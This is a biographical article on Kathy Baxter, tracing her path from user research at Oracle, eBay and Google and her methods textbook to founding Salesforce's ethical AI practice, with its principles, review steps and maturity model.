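# Kathy Baxter: from user research to Salesforce's ethical AI practice

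## Training, user research and the book Understanding Your Users, 1991 to 2015

Kathy Baxter is Principal Architect of Responsible AI & Tech at Salesforce, an American company that makes software businesses use to manage sales, marketing and customer service. She trained as a psychologist and worked at Oracle, eBay and Google for about 17 years, studying how people use software, before moving to Salesforce in 2015. She also co-wrote *Understanding Your Users*, a textbook of research methods now in its second edition.

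### Engineering psychology at Georgia Tech

Baxter holds a bachelor's degree in applied psychology and a master's in engineering psychology, both from the Georgia Institute of Technology, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Kathy Baxter*. Engineering psychology, or human factors, is the study of human perception, thinking and error, applied to the design of machines and software. People in the field tend to assume that a mistake many users make is caused by a fault in the design. If clerks keep deleting the wrong record, an engineering psychologist looks at the delete button's position and label and at how much the clerks have to remember when they use it, then tests a revised design with users.

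Baxter went on to work on usability and user experience (UX). In an essay for EPIC, a community of researchers who practise ethnography inside companies, Baxter, Catherine Courage and Kelly Caine define a system's usability as how effectively, efficiently and satisfyingly people can get their tasks done with it. UX is broader and includes everything a person encounters when dealing with a product, from the branding to customer support, as well as how the product makes them feel and the social setting in which they use it. UX researchers study how people use a product and what they need from it, to guide its design. A usability test of a cash machine would show whether people can withdraw money without pressing the wrong key. UX researchers studying the same machine might also find that some customers visit it every morning only to check their balance.

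In a podcast interview, Radical AI's *What do you need to know about AI Ethics*, Baxter recalled spending a couple of years as a graduate student working on software for adults who could not read well. She did the research in prisons because, she said, they were the main place where American adults received literacy teaching. She connected her interest in social justice to her childhood in a small Georgia town. Her mother raised two children alone, working two and sometimes three jobs, and there was often no money for a 15-cent carton of chocolate milk at school.

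Consent is a hard problem in research with prisoners who read poorly. American universities generally put studies of people before an institutional review board, a committee that weighs the risks to participants, and researchers then ask each participant to sign a consent form. A prisoner may not feel free to refuse, and someone who cannot read has to trust the researcher about what the form says. Baxter did not describe in the interview how she handled consent in the prisons. She later described the problem of consent forms that participants cannot read, in almost the same terms, in her essay with Courage and Caine.

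### Usability engineer at Oracle, then eBay

Baxter started at Oracle, the database and business software company, in 1998, according to Business Insider's *How Salesforce's AI ethics chief pitched her own job* (2019). She was a usability engineer, the usual title at the time. The main part of that job is running usability tests, in which a researcher gives one of a product's intended users a set of tasks and watches where they go wrong. At Oracle, those users included system and database administrators.

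Many of the older white men Baxter tested did not take her seriously. She told Radical AI that they spoke slowly to her, used small words and gave incomplete answers because they assumed she would not follow. She could change little about herself, but she worked hard to lose her strong Southern accent. The men's behavior was insulting, and it was also a problem for the research, because a participant who simplifies his answers gives the researcher a false picture of his work, and therefore of what is wrong with the product.

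She also had to persuade product teams that wanted to release first and fix problems later. The usability engineers responded with return-on-investment calculations, which compared the cost of testing a design before launch and changing it while that was still easy with the cost of making the same fix after launch. A late fix could involve new code, more testing, rewritten help pages and calls to customer support. Baxter said it was much more expensive, but she gave no figures, and any such calculation requires a guess at how many users would have hit the problem without testing. At Salesforce, she applied the same argument to AI under the name of ethical debt.

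She moved from Oracle to eBay, the online marketplace. *About the Authors*, in the 2015 edition of her textbook, lists her as a Senior User Experience Researcher at both companies, though it probably applies the newer job title to her Oracle years. Her biographies don't specify what she studied at eBay.

### Ten years at Google

Baxter joined Google in 2005. Her research there covered advertising, business applications and search, and by 2015 she was a Staff User Experience Researcher and manager of the company's global UX infrastructure team. The team supported research ethics, participant recruitment, research labs and the development of research tools across Google, according to the publisher's biography of her for the first edition of the textbook *Understanding Your Users* (Baxter and Courage, 2004).

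Researchers on dozens of products need study participants, rooms to observe them in, software to collect their answers, and some agreement about consent and payment. If each product group makes its own arrangements, the rules for participants differ from one study to the next. Most companies have no institutional review board, as Baxter and her co-authors point out in the EPIC essay, so a central team whose responsibilities included research ethics filled part of that gap. This was also Baxter's first job with ethics in its description.

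She also clashed with colleagues over values. She told Radical AI that in Google's early years she was much older than most of the staff and one of very few mothers, and that she had to argue with men who took naps and phone calls in the room set aside for mothers to pump milk. She told Business Insider that people inside Google were discussing the ethics of product features such as YouTube's autoplay long before the public was.

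Outside Google, she served on the conference committees of CHI, the main academic meeting on human-computer interaction; EPIC; and the early meetings of the Usability Professionals Association. The proceedings of EPIC (2013) list her as sponsorship lead for the United States. She also wrote essays for the EPIC community, which are collected on EPIC's author page *Kathy Baxter*. In one, she called for an end to sexual harassment in fieldwork, after learning at an anthropology conference discussion how often it happened to students sent to remote sites in small teams under a single supervisor. Another was about a method her colleagues at Google had been using for three years.

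### Experience sampling, step by step

Search logs record what people typed and clicked, but not why they did so or what questions they never typed. Baxter illustrated this in Google's *ESM Versus Logs*, an abstract for an anthropology conference, with the example of Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated the spread of flu from search queries. It overestimated the number of cases in 2013 because heavy news coverage had made people curious about flu, and they searched for the same words that had earlier indicated illness.

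Experience sampling prompts people at moments through the day to report what they are doing or need. Psychologists have used it since the 1970s, at first with alarms and telephone calls to people's homes. Smartphones made it far easier, and Google's researchers ran their studies on PACO, an app by Bob Evans. Jon Wiley, then lead user experience designer for Google search, explained the company's reason in the Benton Institute's *How Google Plans to Find the UnGoogleable*. He said that to fulfil its mission, Google had to discover needs that people kept hidden from it, whether or not they had acted on them.

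*Photographing Information Needs*, a CHI 2014 paper by Yue, Litt and colleagues, gives the clearest description of one of these studies. Its eight authors included Baxter, who was the corresponding author. The study ran from March to May 2013.

1. The researchers recruited more than 1,000 owners of Android phones in 46 states and Washington, D.C. They took them in five waves of 200 to 250 people, five days per wave, and had each person install PACO.
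2. Eight times a day, at random moments between 9 a.m. and 7 p.m., the app asked for the person's most recent information need. The participant described it in a sentence, rated its importance and urgency, and could add a photo. A prompt expired after an hour. People could also enter a need without a prompt.
3. In the evening the participants sat down at a computer, saw their own entries from that day, and answered further questions: why they had wanted the information, how much of it they had found, and how easy it was to find.
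4. Those who answered at least five prompts a day and every evening survey for five days received $200. Three answers and the evening survey on three days earned $150.

Splitting the questions between short prompts and an evening survey is a compromise between eight long questionnaires a day, which would drive people away, and one at night, which would rely on memory. The prompts record each need while it is fresh, and the participant's own words and pictures help with recall in the evening. The method still interrupts people, and those who agree to this may differ from those who refuse. Yue and colleagues cite completion rates of only 50 to 80 percent in earlier studies with eight or more prompts a day.

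The study produced 33,180 reported needs. The researchers discarded about 7,000 because they had no evening survey, and about 1,000 more because the entry had no content ("nothing", "no need") or was about the study itself. That left 25,368 needs from 1,013 people. *You too can collect big data!*, Avrekh, Baxter and Evans's write-up of a 2014 workshop for ethnographers, very likely describes the same study. It reports 1,200 participants, 186 variables and 4.756 million cells of data. Dividing the cells by the variables gives about 25,600 rows, close to the count in the CHI paper. So the "big data" was about 25,000 short answers with many variables for each, which is small compared with a search log but enormous for a diary study. Baxter told the workshop that researchers without access to company logs could gather data on this scale themselves, with participants' consent and a dashboard where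 participants could see their own answers.

In the CHI paper, Yue and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether the photos were worth having. Only 312 people sent any, 889 in total. The table uses their figures to compare entries from people who never sent a photo with entries from people who did, separated into those with and without a photo.

| | Never sent a photo | Sent photos, but not with this entry | Entry with a photo |
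|---|---|---|---|
| Entries kept for analysis | 17,182 | 7,297 | 889 |
| Incomplete (no evening survey) | 20.5% | 22% | 17.1% |
| Invalid | 2.9% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Average words on what the need was | 8.00 | 8.23 | 9.13 |
| Average words on why | 13.54 | 14.88 | 16.27 |

Photos were expected to shorten the first answer, since a picture can stand in for words, but the answers with photos were the longest. The last two columns come from the same group of people, so diligence alone does not explain the gap between them. But participants chose what to photograph, and they may have picked the needs they already had more to say about. In that case, the photo itself had no effect on the answer's length. Testing this would require assigning photos at random, which this study did not do.

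About 35 percent of the women sent at least one photo, compared with 27 percent of the men, and people over 40 sent photos more often than those aged 18 to 23. A researcher who looked only at entries with photos would therefore overrepresent women and older participants.

Twelve researchers then judged the photos, three to each photo, reading the text before they saw the picture. They rated 8.9 percent irrelevant and 56 percent relevant but unhelpful. The remaining 35.1 percent gave them new information, such as which fish a participant meant by "this fish". The judges often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.53 on relevance and 0.35 on usefulness. Yue and colleagues call both moderate, but by the labels statisticians commonly use the second is only fair, which makes the finding that about one in three photos was useful less certain.

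Baxter continued to teach the method. She and her two colleagues from the workshop presented *Using Experience Sampling Methodology to Collect Deep Data About Your Users* (2015) at CHI in Seoul, a few months before the second edition of her textbook came out.

### The 2014 finding on job hunting

Baxter said in the interview with Business Insider that she conducted a study in 2014 that found Google's search engine weak at helping people look for work, and that she pressed the company's executives to improve it. She did not name the study's method, but the finding may have come from one of the experience-sampling studies that Google's search team ran every year.

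She said the obstacle was that the executives lived in a "Silicon Valley bubble" and did not understand people on the financial edge, who start the day at a cash machine to see whether they can afford lunch. Poor job listings are a serious failure for such people, but an executive who has not needed a job listing in years is unlikely to come across the problem.

Google eventually launched a job search in the United States in June 2017, about two years after Baxter left and three years after her study. Radancy's *How Google for Jobs Is Connecting the Dots*, a recruitment-marketing firm's blog post from February 2018, gives the date as June 20, 2017, and Randstad Enterprise's *The benefits of Google for Jobs for employers* also has June 2017. Business Insider wrongly dates the launch to 2018, three years after Baxter left, and quotes her calling the gap a long one. The "three years" may come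 from the time between her study and the launch.

Her complaint about the delay still holds after the correction. It is unclear whether her study had any part in the product, and she did not claim in the interview that it had. Google did further research with job seekers, which is the subject of Google Design's *Method Podcast, Episode 19*.

### The textbook

Baxter wrote the first edition of *Understanding Your Users* with Catherine Courage, who had also worked at Oracle and later directed user experience at Salesforce. The 781-page book was published at the turn of 2005. Baxter and Courage concentrate on finding out what users need before there is anything to test. At the time, many companies took user research to mean a usability test near the end of development.

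*Understanding Your Users* covers seven methods: interviews, surveys, wants and needs analysis, card sorting, group task analysis, focus groups and field studies. In a card sort, for example, participants group cards labelled with a website's contents in ways that make sense to them, which can help the researcher decide how to organise the menus. Each method's chapter explains how to prepare, run the session, analyse the results and present them. Other chapters cover winning over managers, recruiting participants, building a lab, and what to do when someone arrives late or refuses to be filmed.

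Steve Krug, author of a popular book on web usability, wrote in a promotional endorsement on the publisher's page that he wished he had had the book ten years earlier. One online index lists 225 citations of the 2015 edition, and Levin (2024), writing for EPIC, cites it on the precarious position of ethnographers in companies. Citation counts leave out most of the book's intended readers, who run studies and seldom publish.

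The second edition of *Understanding Your Users* (Baxter, Courage and Caine, 2015) added Kelly Caine of Clemson University as an author and, by the publisher's count, more than 30 percent new content. It dropped the chapters on wants and needs analysis and group task analysis, and added chapters on diary studies and evaluation methods. The diary chapter includes a case called "the DIN method". DIN stands for "daily information need" in the CHI paper, so the case seems to come directly from Google's experience sampling.

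In their EPIC essay, the three authors describe what had changed in ten years. The field had moved from usability to user experience. "Agile" development, in which teams build in short cycles, left less time for long studies later on and made early research more important. Phones and wearable devices had led researchers to work outside the lab, and online tools let them interview people at a distance. It had also become easier to study vulnerable people.

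The third chapter of both editions is about ethics. In the first version, *Ethical and Legal Considerations*, Courage and Baxter write that readers are responsible for protecting the participants, the company and the data, even if they are "just" doing research. The 2015 version repeats this and adds a section on the difference between policies, laws and ethics.

The essay is more concrete about how consent can fail. A fee that is ordinary in Silicon Valley may exceed a month's income elsewhere, and someone who badly needs the money may let researchers into their home against their wishes. If a child takes a prototype home, siblings and parents will probably use it too, becoming participants without having consented. Baxter and her co-authors write that most companies have no review board, so researchers have to take personal responsibility for such questions, while the demand for ever faster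 data leaves less time to consider them.

Baxter returned to the point after moving to Salesforce, in an essay for EPIC arguing that the community needed its own ethical guidelines. Her example was Philip Zimbardo's Stanford Prison Experiment, which studied why good people do evil things and had to stop after six days because it was leading participants to do such things. She wrote that Zimbardo had meant well, as do nearly all researchers whose studies harm someone.

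## How she created a full-time AI ethics post at Salesforce, 2015 to 2019

### Business software and the turn to AI

Baxter's mother cried when she heard that her daughter was leaving Google for Salesforce. Baxter recalled to Radical AI that her mother asked what she was going to tell her friends, since nobody had heard of the company. Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which businesses use to keep records of each customer, such as orders, emails and complaints. Baxter explained to outsiders that the person who answers at a call centre, or who rings to sell you something, is most likely using it. Clients use the software over the internet, and Salesforce divides it into "clouds" by department, such as Service Cloud for customer service.

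Baxter started as a user experience researcher and was working on Salesforce's Service Cloud by 2016. According to her profile on Humantic, a site for salespeople, she left Google in October 2015 and held the title of User Research Architect at Salesforce from October 2017. She told Business Insider that an architect in tech is anybody whose work spans the entire company.

Salesforce launched its AI features on September 19, 2016, under the name Einstein. In the launch announcement, Salesforce (2016) argued that most companies could not build AI for themselves because they would have to bring together data from many systems, hire data scientists to build predictive models, and pay engineers to keep the models running. Salesforce already held its clients' customer records, and millions of users added to them every day, so it could train the models and show the results on the screens where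 the clients' staff already worked. A sales representative with several hundred possible buyers would see a score for each one, and a service agent would get suggested replies to a complaint. Many of the features would cost extra.

The same announcement introduced a research group under Richard Socher, the company's chief scientist. Marc Benioff, the co-founder and chief executive, said that Salesforce would become an "AI first" company. In the Salesforce Developer Podcast's *Ethical AI with Kathy Baxter* (2023), Baxter said she took this to mean using machine learning to make people's existing tasks easier and faster.

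### Tay and the planned chatbot

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned from the messages people sent it, and users soon found that more hateful messages produced more hateful replies. Microsoft withdrew it within a day, and Baxter remembers it as less than 12 hours.

She paid attention because the first AI product that Service Cloud planned to release was also a chatbot. She told the podcast that her reaction was, "Oh God, how do we not do that?" The September announcement listed no chatbot among Service Cloud's features, so the product was probably not close to release and she had time to work out an answer.

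Hostile users can teach a chatbot to be abusive if it keeps learning from them, as Tay did. A less conspicuous risk is that the chatbot picks up insults and stereotypes before any customer uses it, because developers also train language software on text from sites such as Twitter and Reddit. A bot that only chooses among replies written by staff is largely safe from both risks, but much less capable. Salesforce had a further reason to worry because its clients would be putting the bot in front of their own customers, and any insult would go out under the client's name.

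Baxter read up on how software interprets and generates language, how toxicity and bias get into it and how developers might keep them out, then took what she learned to the product team. In the podcast she said developers can clean the training data and block particular phrases. She said the designers of home voice assistants had made them answer an abusive question with a polite refusal and stop responding if the user persisted, so that pushing further was no fun. She also wanted teams to ask how somebody might use a product with "intentional malice or alarming stupidity".

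Many clients told Baxter they wanted to replace all their customer service staff with chatbots. She thought the technology of the time was nowhere near good enough and that complicated problems would always need a person, though she was happy to talk to a bot to reset a password.

### Two jobs at once

Baxter moved on from the chatbot to the rest of Einstein. She contacted the user researchers working on AI in the other clouds and discussed what harm each feature might do. By her account, she did this for about 18 months before April 2018, which puts the start around October 2016, just after the Einstein launch. Nobody had assigned her the work, and she was still Service Cloud's user researcher. She told VentureBeat in 2021 that by 2018 she was doing the equivalent of two full-time jobs.

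In her first talks around the company, she showed some of the worst examples of AI she could find. She told Radical AI that people in the audience gasped, thanked her for an amazing presentation and then did nothing. When she followed up, teams replied that they were "just doing sales software", not recommending parole or predicting crime, and asked what could be risky about that. She concluded that she had to talk about the particular feature a team was building, and tell a writer something different from what she told an engineer.

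The World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2022), a case study of Salesforce, gives a more positive account. In it, Baxter recalls how easily she found "like-minded souls", and how the first teams she worked with became "ambassadors" for ethics. Two of its four lead authors worked for Salesforce. The two accounts can both be true, since agreeing with an ethicist is easier than changing a product. But in a January 2019 blog post, which Business Insider quoted, Baxter wrote that people usually nod along with an ethicist in Silicon Valley, and then there is "radio silence". She wrote that within months of getting the job, so it is probably closer to how the period felt.

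By June 2018 she was also discussing the subject in public, though her job title was still Research Architect. She talked about chatbots, biased training data and fairness on The Human Show, a podcast on social science in industry, in the episode *Kathy Baxter, Research Architect Salesforce* (2018). The hosts linked to a two-part essay she had already published on building ethics into AI.

### The pitch

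Baxter wanted to work with Socher because his scientists built many of the models used in the products. She had been emailing him about her research but had heard nothing back. In April 2018 she went to an event of 200 to 250 people where he was giving the closing keynote. Late in the day she still hadn't seen him, so she showed her Salesforce badge at the registration desk and said she was supposed to be having coffee with him. She admitted to the podcast that this was "not very ethical of me." The staff told her he was ill, would arrive five minutes before his talk and would leave straight after it.

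Baxter waited behind a cement pillar with a view of the door, stepped out while Socher's assistant was collecting his badge, and gave him a three-minute summary of her work. Socher asked whether she had thought of doing it full-time as a research scientist. She had not, because she was a psychologist with no training in computer science. He told her to let him know if she changed her mind, and walked off.

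Socher then seems to have begun asking her for advice. She told Business Insider that, before she had the post, he would bring her into conversations with Benioff to comment on the ethical implications. This is consistent with the unanswered emails only if it happened after the April meeting.

In August she sent him a job description. She wrote it as a V2MOM, the format Salesforce uses for planning at every level, from the whole company down to the individual employee. The letters stand for five headings:

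1. Vision: what the person or team wants to achieve.
2. Values: what matters most in pursuing it.
3. Methods: the work they will do, usually in order of priority.
4. Obstacles: what could stop them.
5. Measures: how they will know whether they have succeeded.

Everyone at Salesforce can read everyone else's V2MOM, and managers use them to check progress. The format suited a job that did not yet exist, because the writer has to explain what the duties are for and how to tell if they are working, not just list them as in an ordinary job description. It is difficult to tell whether an ethicist's work is working, because success mostly means preventing problems.

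Socher agreed that the company needed someone full-time and took the proposal to Benioff, who agreed too. Six days later Baxter was on Socher's team. The accounts differ slightly on what the six days cover. In the podcast she seems to count from Benioff's approval to the email confirming her transfer, while in Business Insider's headline they run from her pitch to its approval.

She then asked Socher which job ladder, the set of grades that determines pay and promotion, she should be on. At other companies, she said, the lack of a ladder would have been reason enough to refuse the job. Socher and the personnel department saw no need for a new one, because she had already been doing the work for 18 months as a user researcher and could stay on the user research ladder. Her new title was Architect, Ethical AI Practice, and she describes herself as the first person at Salesforce whose role was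 solely the ethical creation and design of products.

The pillar, the email and the six days are Baxter's own recollections, but other sources support the timing. The Human Show used her old title on June 11, 2018. *Beyond Bias* (2018), the research firm AnswerLab's write-up of a breakfast talk she gave on November 7, uses her new one. Humantic dates the change to August.

### Accounts that merge the dates

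Baxter joined Salesforce in 2015, began working on AI ethics in 2016 and got the full-time ethics post in August 2018. Several accounts conflate these dates. VentureBeat's introduction to its 2021 interview dates her pitch for the job to 2016, but Baxter gives the date as August 2018 in her first answer. The Org's profile *Kathy Baxter* lists her ethical AI title from October 2015, almost a year before Salesforce Einstein existed. The World Economic Forum's timeline places the start of the practice inside the AI research organisation in 2016, when Baxter was still a researcher for Service Cloud.

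Business Insider reports that Benioff's stance on ethical issues attracted her to Salesforce, "citing his support for Proposition C", a San Francisco measure that taxes large companies to pay for services for homeless people. But voters passed the measure in November 2018, three years after she joined. She may have mentioned it as a recent example of his views, and the reporter may have mistaken it for her motive. She told Radical AI that she was drawn to Benioff's general position that a business can do well and do good, and she did not mention the measure.

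### The border contract and the Office of Ethical and Humane Use

In June 2018, while Baxter was working on her pitch, more than 650 Salesforce employees petitioned Benioff over the company's contracts with US Customs and Border Protection. The government was then separating migrant children from their parents at the border. The contracts covered personnel software and tools for managing border activities and dealing with the public, according to *Salesforce Employees Petition CEO Marc Benioff Over Contracts With Border Authorities* (Meyer, 2018). The employees asked the company to re-examine the relationship. Emily Witt, who co-wrote the letter, told the World Economic Forum that they also wanted Salesforce to examine how people used all of its products. She and her co-authors, who were designers and researchers, called for changes to product development as well as rules for customers.

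Benioff kept the contract. He was on holiday when the letter circulated, and wrote in a memo that he had "heard" the employees' concerns and was proud of them for organising (Fortune, 2018). Salesforce said it would give $1 million to groups helping the separated families. In July Benioff announced an Office of Ethical and Humane Use of Technology, which would look for such problems in advance to avoid what he called "ethics whack-a-mole".

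He placed it inside the Office of Equality, under Tony Prophet, the chief equality officer. Prophet was still running it in late September, while the company recruited a permanent head, according to CIO's *Marc Benioff calls for "ethical and humane use of technology"* (2018). Benioff spent 20 minutes of his keynote at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, on the company's values and the ethical use of technology. Outside the hall, activists had put up a cage with a sign reading "detention centre powered by Salesforce".

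Paula Goldman took over as Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer on January 7, 2019. Salesforce had announced her appointment in December 2018, so some accounts put her arrival in that year. She came from Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder, where she had led the Tech and Society Solutions Lab, and she had already sat on the new office's advisory council. Her Harvard doctoral dissertation was about how unorthodox ideas become mainstream.

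Benioff announced the Office in July 2018, the month before Baxter made her pitch. The announcement may have helped her get the post, since a chief executive who had just promised an ethics office had good reason to approve an AI ethicist. The Female Quotient's profile *Kathy Baxter* makes the largest claim for her influence on the Office, that her concerns about chatbots in 2016 started work that "grew into" it. Salesforce suggested something similar in an August 2020 article on ethics in its AI, which wrongly has Baxter getting her post first and the company founding the Office "before long".

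Baxter's practice and the Office also began in separate parts of the company, the practice in AI research and the Office in Equality. According to the World Economic Forum, Goldman began centralising the work by finding out who at Salesforce was already working on ethics, and Baxter was one of the people she found. In Salesforce's 2020 history of the Office, Goldman credited the Equality team with the foundation she inherited. More recently, in CXOTalk's *Salesforce's Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer*, she credited the leadership and the employees who had been asking questions about advanced technology, "especially AI". That description would include Baxter and many others.

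Almost all of these accounts come from the company or people close to it. Even Principia Advisory's *Pioneering technology, responsibly*, which traces the Office to the border contract, is the work of consultants who helped write its principles. Still, journalists reported the petition at the time, and Salesforce has little to gain by tracing its ethics office to a protest over a contract it kept. The petition therefore better explains the Office's founding. Baxter's practice supplied much of the Office's later AI expertise, after Salesforce brought the two together under Goldman, a change it had completed by 2021. She may also have helped make colleagues receptive to the idea, but it is unclear whether anyone who wrote the petition had heard her speak.

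Yoav Schlesinger joined Baxter's practice from the same Omidyar lab that Goldman had led. He was a founding member of the lab and helped develop EthicalOS, a toolkit for product managers to spot risks in what they are building, according to Salesforce's *Yoav Schlesinger*. By August 2020 he was a Principal in the practice. Baxter told Radical AI that people react viscerally when they feel their values are threatened, and that an ethicist who provokes this loses goodwill and makes no progress. She had watched Schlesinger in meetings where voices were rising, and said he could bring everyone back to agreement in a couple of sentences.

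## How the ethical AI practice works

Baxter's team was too small to examine every AI feature at Salesforce. It gave product teams principles and procedures for finding harm in their own work, and wanted them to call in an ethicist when the risk was moderate or high.

### The Trusted AI Principles

Salesforce's Trusted AI Principles commit the company to AI that is responsible, accountable, transparent, empowering and inclusive. According to Salesforce's 2020 article on ethics in its AI, the groundwork for the principles was in place by the end of Baxter's first year in the post. In its later guidance on AI agents, the company dates the principles to 2018 and credits them to the Office of Ethical and Humane Use.

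Most large technology companies have published a similar list. In *AI Ethics Maturity Model*, her guide for other companies, Baxter (2024) warns that a firm that only posts generic principles on its website is probably "ethics washing". She pairs each of Salesforce's principles with things the company does.

| Principle | What Salesforce promises | Examples of what it does |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | To safeguard human rights and the data in its care | Works with human rights experts; shares its research openly |
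| Accountable | To seek feedback, keep improving and obey regulations | Sends high-risk research papers to outside ethics reviewers |
| Transparent | To guide users through the AI's recommendations and explain how it was developed and its limits | Tries to make models explainable; leaves customers in control of their data and models |
| Empowering | To promote growth and jobs, and give customers tools to use AI responsibly | Offers free AI lessons on Trailhead, its training site |
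| Inclusive | To respect the values of everyone affected, not just the creators | Tests models on diverse data; runs consequence scanning workshops |

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. A reviewer can find out whether a team held a workshop, but would struggle to show that a sales feature promotes employment.

### A feature on its way to release

Salesforce's teams build software in short cycles and plan each release in advance. Baxter helped add ethical questions to that planning, which NVIDIA's AI Podcast calls release readiness planning. In the development cycle she sets out for other companies, the team first asks whether the product should exist, who it is for, what the team is assuming and which risks it already knows about. The responsible principle applies at this stage, when a bad idea is easiest to abandon.

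The team then holds a consequence scanning workshop, a method devised by the British think tank Doteveryone. It lists a feature's intended and unintended effects and plans how to reduce the harmful ones. It also applies the inclusive principle by asking whom the feature will affect and whom the design leaves out.

Baxter told Radical AI that every role on the team takes part, because different people can fix different problems. If an administrator might turn on a risky setting by accident, for example, a writer can add guidance on the screen, or an engineer can make the accidental change impossible. The engineer's solution is safer because it works even if nobody reads the guidance. But a workshop can only turn up harms that someone in the room thinks of, so Baxter's cycle also includes user research and feedback from the communities affected.

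The team then tests the data and the model. Salesforce's Data Science Review Board, run by leaders from research and data science, checks data quality and model building from prototype to production. It asks whether teams have removed bias from the training data and where more may have entered. These checks support the principle of accountability because the team has to show its work to people outside the project.

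Two cases show what can change at this stage. Both come from Baxter or Salesforce, as does the case of the ZIP codes below.

The first was a sentiment analysis model, which classifies text as positive or negative. An engineer noticed a bias early in development, and the team found a small fix that lowered the model's accuracy by two percent. Baxter said the product manager told her he would "happily trade that off". She did not say what the bias was, whom it affected or how accurate the model had been before. She credited the easy decision to Salesforce's values, but the small loss of accuracy must have helped, and a 15 percent loss would have been a harder test of the culture.

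In the second case, the ethics teams worked with Marketing Cloud Einstein, which helps companies choose whom to send advertisements. The product moved from targeting people by demographic group to targeting them by interests and behavior. Salesforce gives the example of makeup. More women than men may buy it, but an advertiser who targets only women misses men who wear it or buy it for someone else, as well as some transgender and non-binary customers. Targeting by behavior lets the advertisement reach a man who has been looking at lipstick. This also benefits the seller, which probably made the change easier to accept. Interests still correlate with gender, so behavioral targeting can reproduce some of the old pattern. Salesforce gave no figures comparing the audience before and after the change.

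Before release, the team also decides what to tell customers, in line with the principle of transparency. Users of Einstein Discovery, a tool for building and explaining predictive models, are often statisticians who want to see the strength and direction of every factor in a prediction. The same detail might overwhelm a sales representative, who needs a shorter explanation.

Salesforce also publishes model cards, which describe what a model is for, how its developers built and tested it, and what its limits are. Baxter compares them to nutrition labels. The company began with cards for its "global" models, which combine data from several sources and serve many customers.

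### ZIP codes and the customer's choice

The empowering principle matters most when customers build models from their own data, as many do. Suppose a bank uses Einstein Discovery to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Its administrator can mark race as a "sensitive field", meaning one that the law may restrict or that may bias the model. The software then looks for proxy variables, which are fields that correlate so closely with the sensitive one that they can stand in for it. In the United States, ZIP code is often a proxy for race because many neighborhoods are segregated. If the bank removed race and kept ZIP code, the model could still give lower scores to people from mostly Black neighborhoods.

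Einstein Discovery flags the ZIP code, but Salesforce lets the administrator decide whether to exclude it, because using the same field can be legitimate in other cases. For example, a college with a mandate to admit students from its own state has a good reason to look at where applicants live.

The search for correlations needs a column for race to compare the other fields with, and many lenders do not record race. In 2019, Baxter described to Business Insider a simpler warning, in which the software recognises standard fields such as age, race and ZIP code and prompts customers to confirm that they want to use them. This works without data on race, but it could miss custom fields that customers create.

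Salesforce usually does not find out what the administrator decided. Baxter said that, unlike Facebook or Google, the company cannot see its customers' data or models, so if customers use them irresponsibly, "there's no way for us to know." Customers pay for this privacy, but it limits what the ethics team can check.

A warning about ZIP codes also does little good if the problem is the customer's business itself. In March 2019, 50 women sued Salesforce, alleging that Backpage, a website notorious for sex trafficking, had used Salesforce's data tools. The suit raised concerns about who buys the software, which work on training data can't address.

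The Ethical Use Policy team, which Salesforce set up in Goldman's Office in 2019, is mainly responsible for deciding which uses to forbid. Salesforce has barred customers from using its software to sell semi-automatic weapons, for example, and does not allow facial recognition with its image-analysis AI. It can enforce a rule more easily when the customer's trade is public than when the violation is a biased loan model, which it could detect only by looking inside the customer's account.

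### Ethical debt and apathy

"Technical debt" is the future work programmers create when they choose a quick solution over a better one. Baxter applies the idea to ethics. A company takes on "ethical debt" when it launches a feature that violates its own principles, perhaps because nobody tested for bias or the team found some and left it in. She also uses the term for the formal log of such problems from earlier releases.

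Ethical debt can cost far more to repair than ordinary technical debt, because the team may have to find new training data and retrain the model, or remove a feature that customers already rely on. Untidy code mostly burdens developers, while ethical debt harms people who had no say in the developer's shortcut, such as someone refused credit by a biased model. Baxter said that such harm tends to fall on the same small groups "over and over and over again", even when each product affects only two percent of the population.

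The argument persuades people only if they think it applies to them. Baxter learned this from her early talks and later tailored her teaching to each team's product and each person's role. She writes in her guide that everyone working on AI should know the company's principles and the restrictions on customers, but that perhaps only engineers and data scientists need to learn how to measure bias. Salesforce also introduces new employees to ethical design at a "bootcamp". Schlesinger says the aim is a "moral muscle memory" that lets product teams spot risks without waiting for the ethicists.

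According to Business Insider, Baxter wrote in her "radio silence" blog post that an ethicist in Silicon Valley struggles with apathy more than hostility. An opponent at least gives a reason she can answer. Baxter told Radical AI that few people reject ethics outright, but if they don't know how to act on it, the result is "a really nice, pleasant conversation."

### The maturity model

In 2019, Business Insider described part of Baxter's job as public relations. She attends conferences and explains Salesforce's approach to AI. The maturity model, which describes four stages by which a company can build an ethics practice, served as both advice and publicity. Salesforce called itself a leader in the field when it announced the model.

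The model was in circulation by September 2021, when Wright (2021) summarised it for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in *AI Ethics Maturity Model*. Baxter is the model's only credited author, but she writes that she and Schlesinger developed it from their experience and from conversations with peers at other large American technology companies.

The first stage is "ad hoc". Someone starts asking whether the company should build something, as well as whether it can. That person finds sympathetic colleagues and reviews products for any team that agrees. Small successes win more support. Creating a formal post can take a year or more, which fits Baxter's own experience of doing the work for 18 months without being assigned to it.

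At the second stage, "organized and repeatable", executives support the work. The company agrees on principles, forms a team and trains its staff. Baxter wants the team to include people from human rights, philosophy, user research, data science and policy, and says the company must not judge them by product launches or revenue, so that they are free to object to a launch. Reviews often begin at the end of development, when they cause the least friction but come too late to replace bad training data. She writes that it may take "a few painful cases" of blocked launches before a company starts reviews earlier.

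By the third stage, "managed and sustainable", managers require checks throughout development. The company has tools to measure and reduce bias, and tracks its progress. Baxter insists that nobody can call a model free of bias, and that a company can only report which biases it looked for, how it measured them, what it found and what it did.

She also wants monitoring after launch, because a system with equal error rates in the laboratory can still harm some groups more than others. Even if a facial recognition system misidentified innocent Black men and innocent white women equally often, the consequences for them would probably differ. Teams with customers abroad need to repeat the work in other languages and cultures, and to hire people in those countries.

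In the last stage, "optimized and innovative", ethicists work with the privacy, legal, design and accessibility teams from start to finish. Sometimes a central group sets standards while individual ethicists work inside product teams. Product plans set aside time to reduce ethical debt, and a feature with poor results does not launch. Baxter adds that people can manipulate metrics, so teams should not base decisions on a single number.

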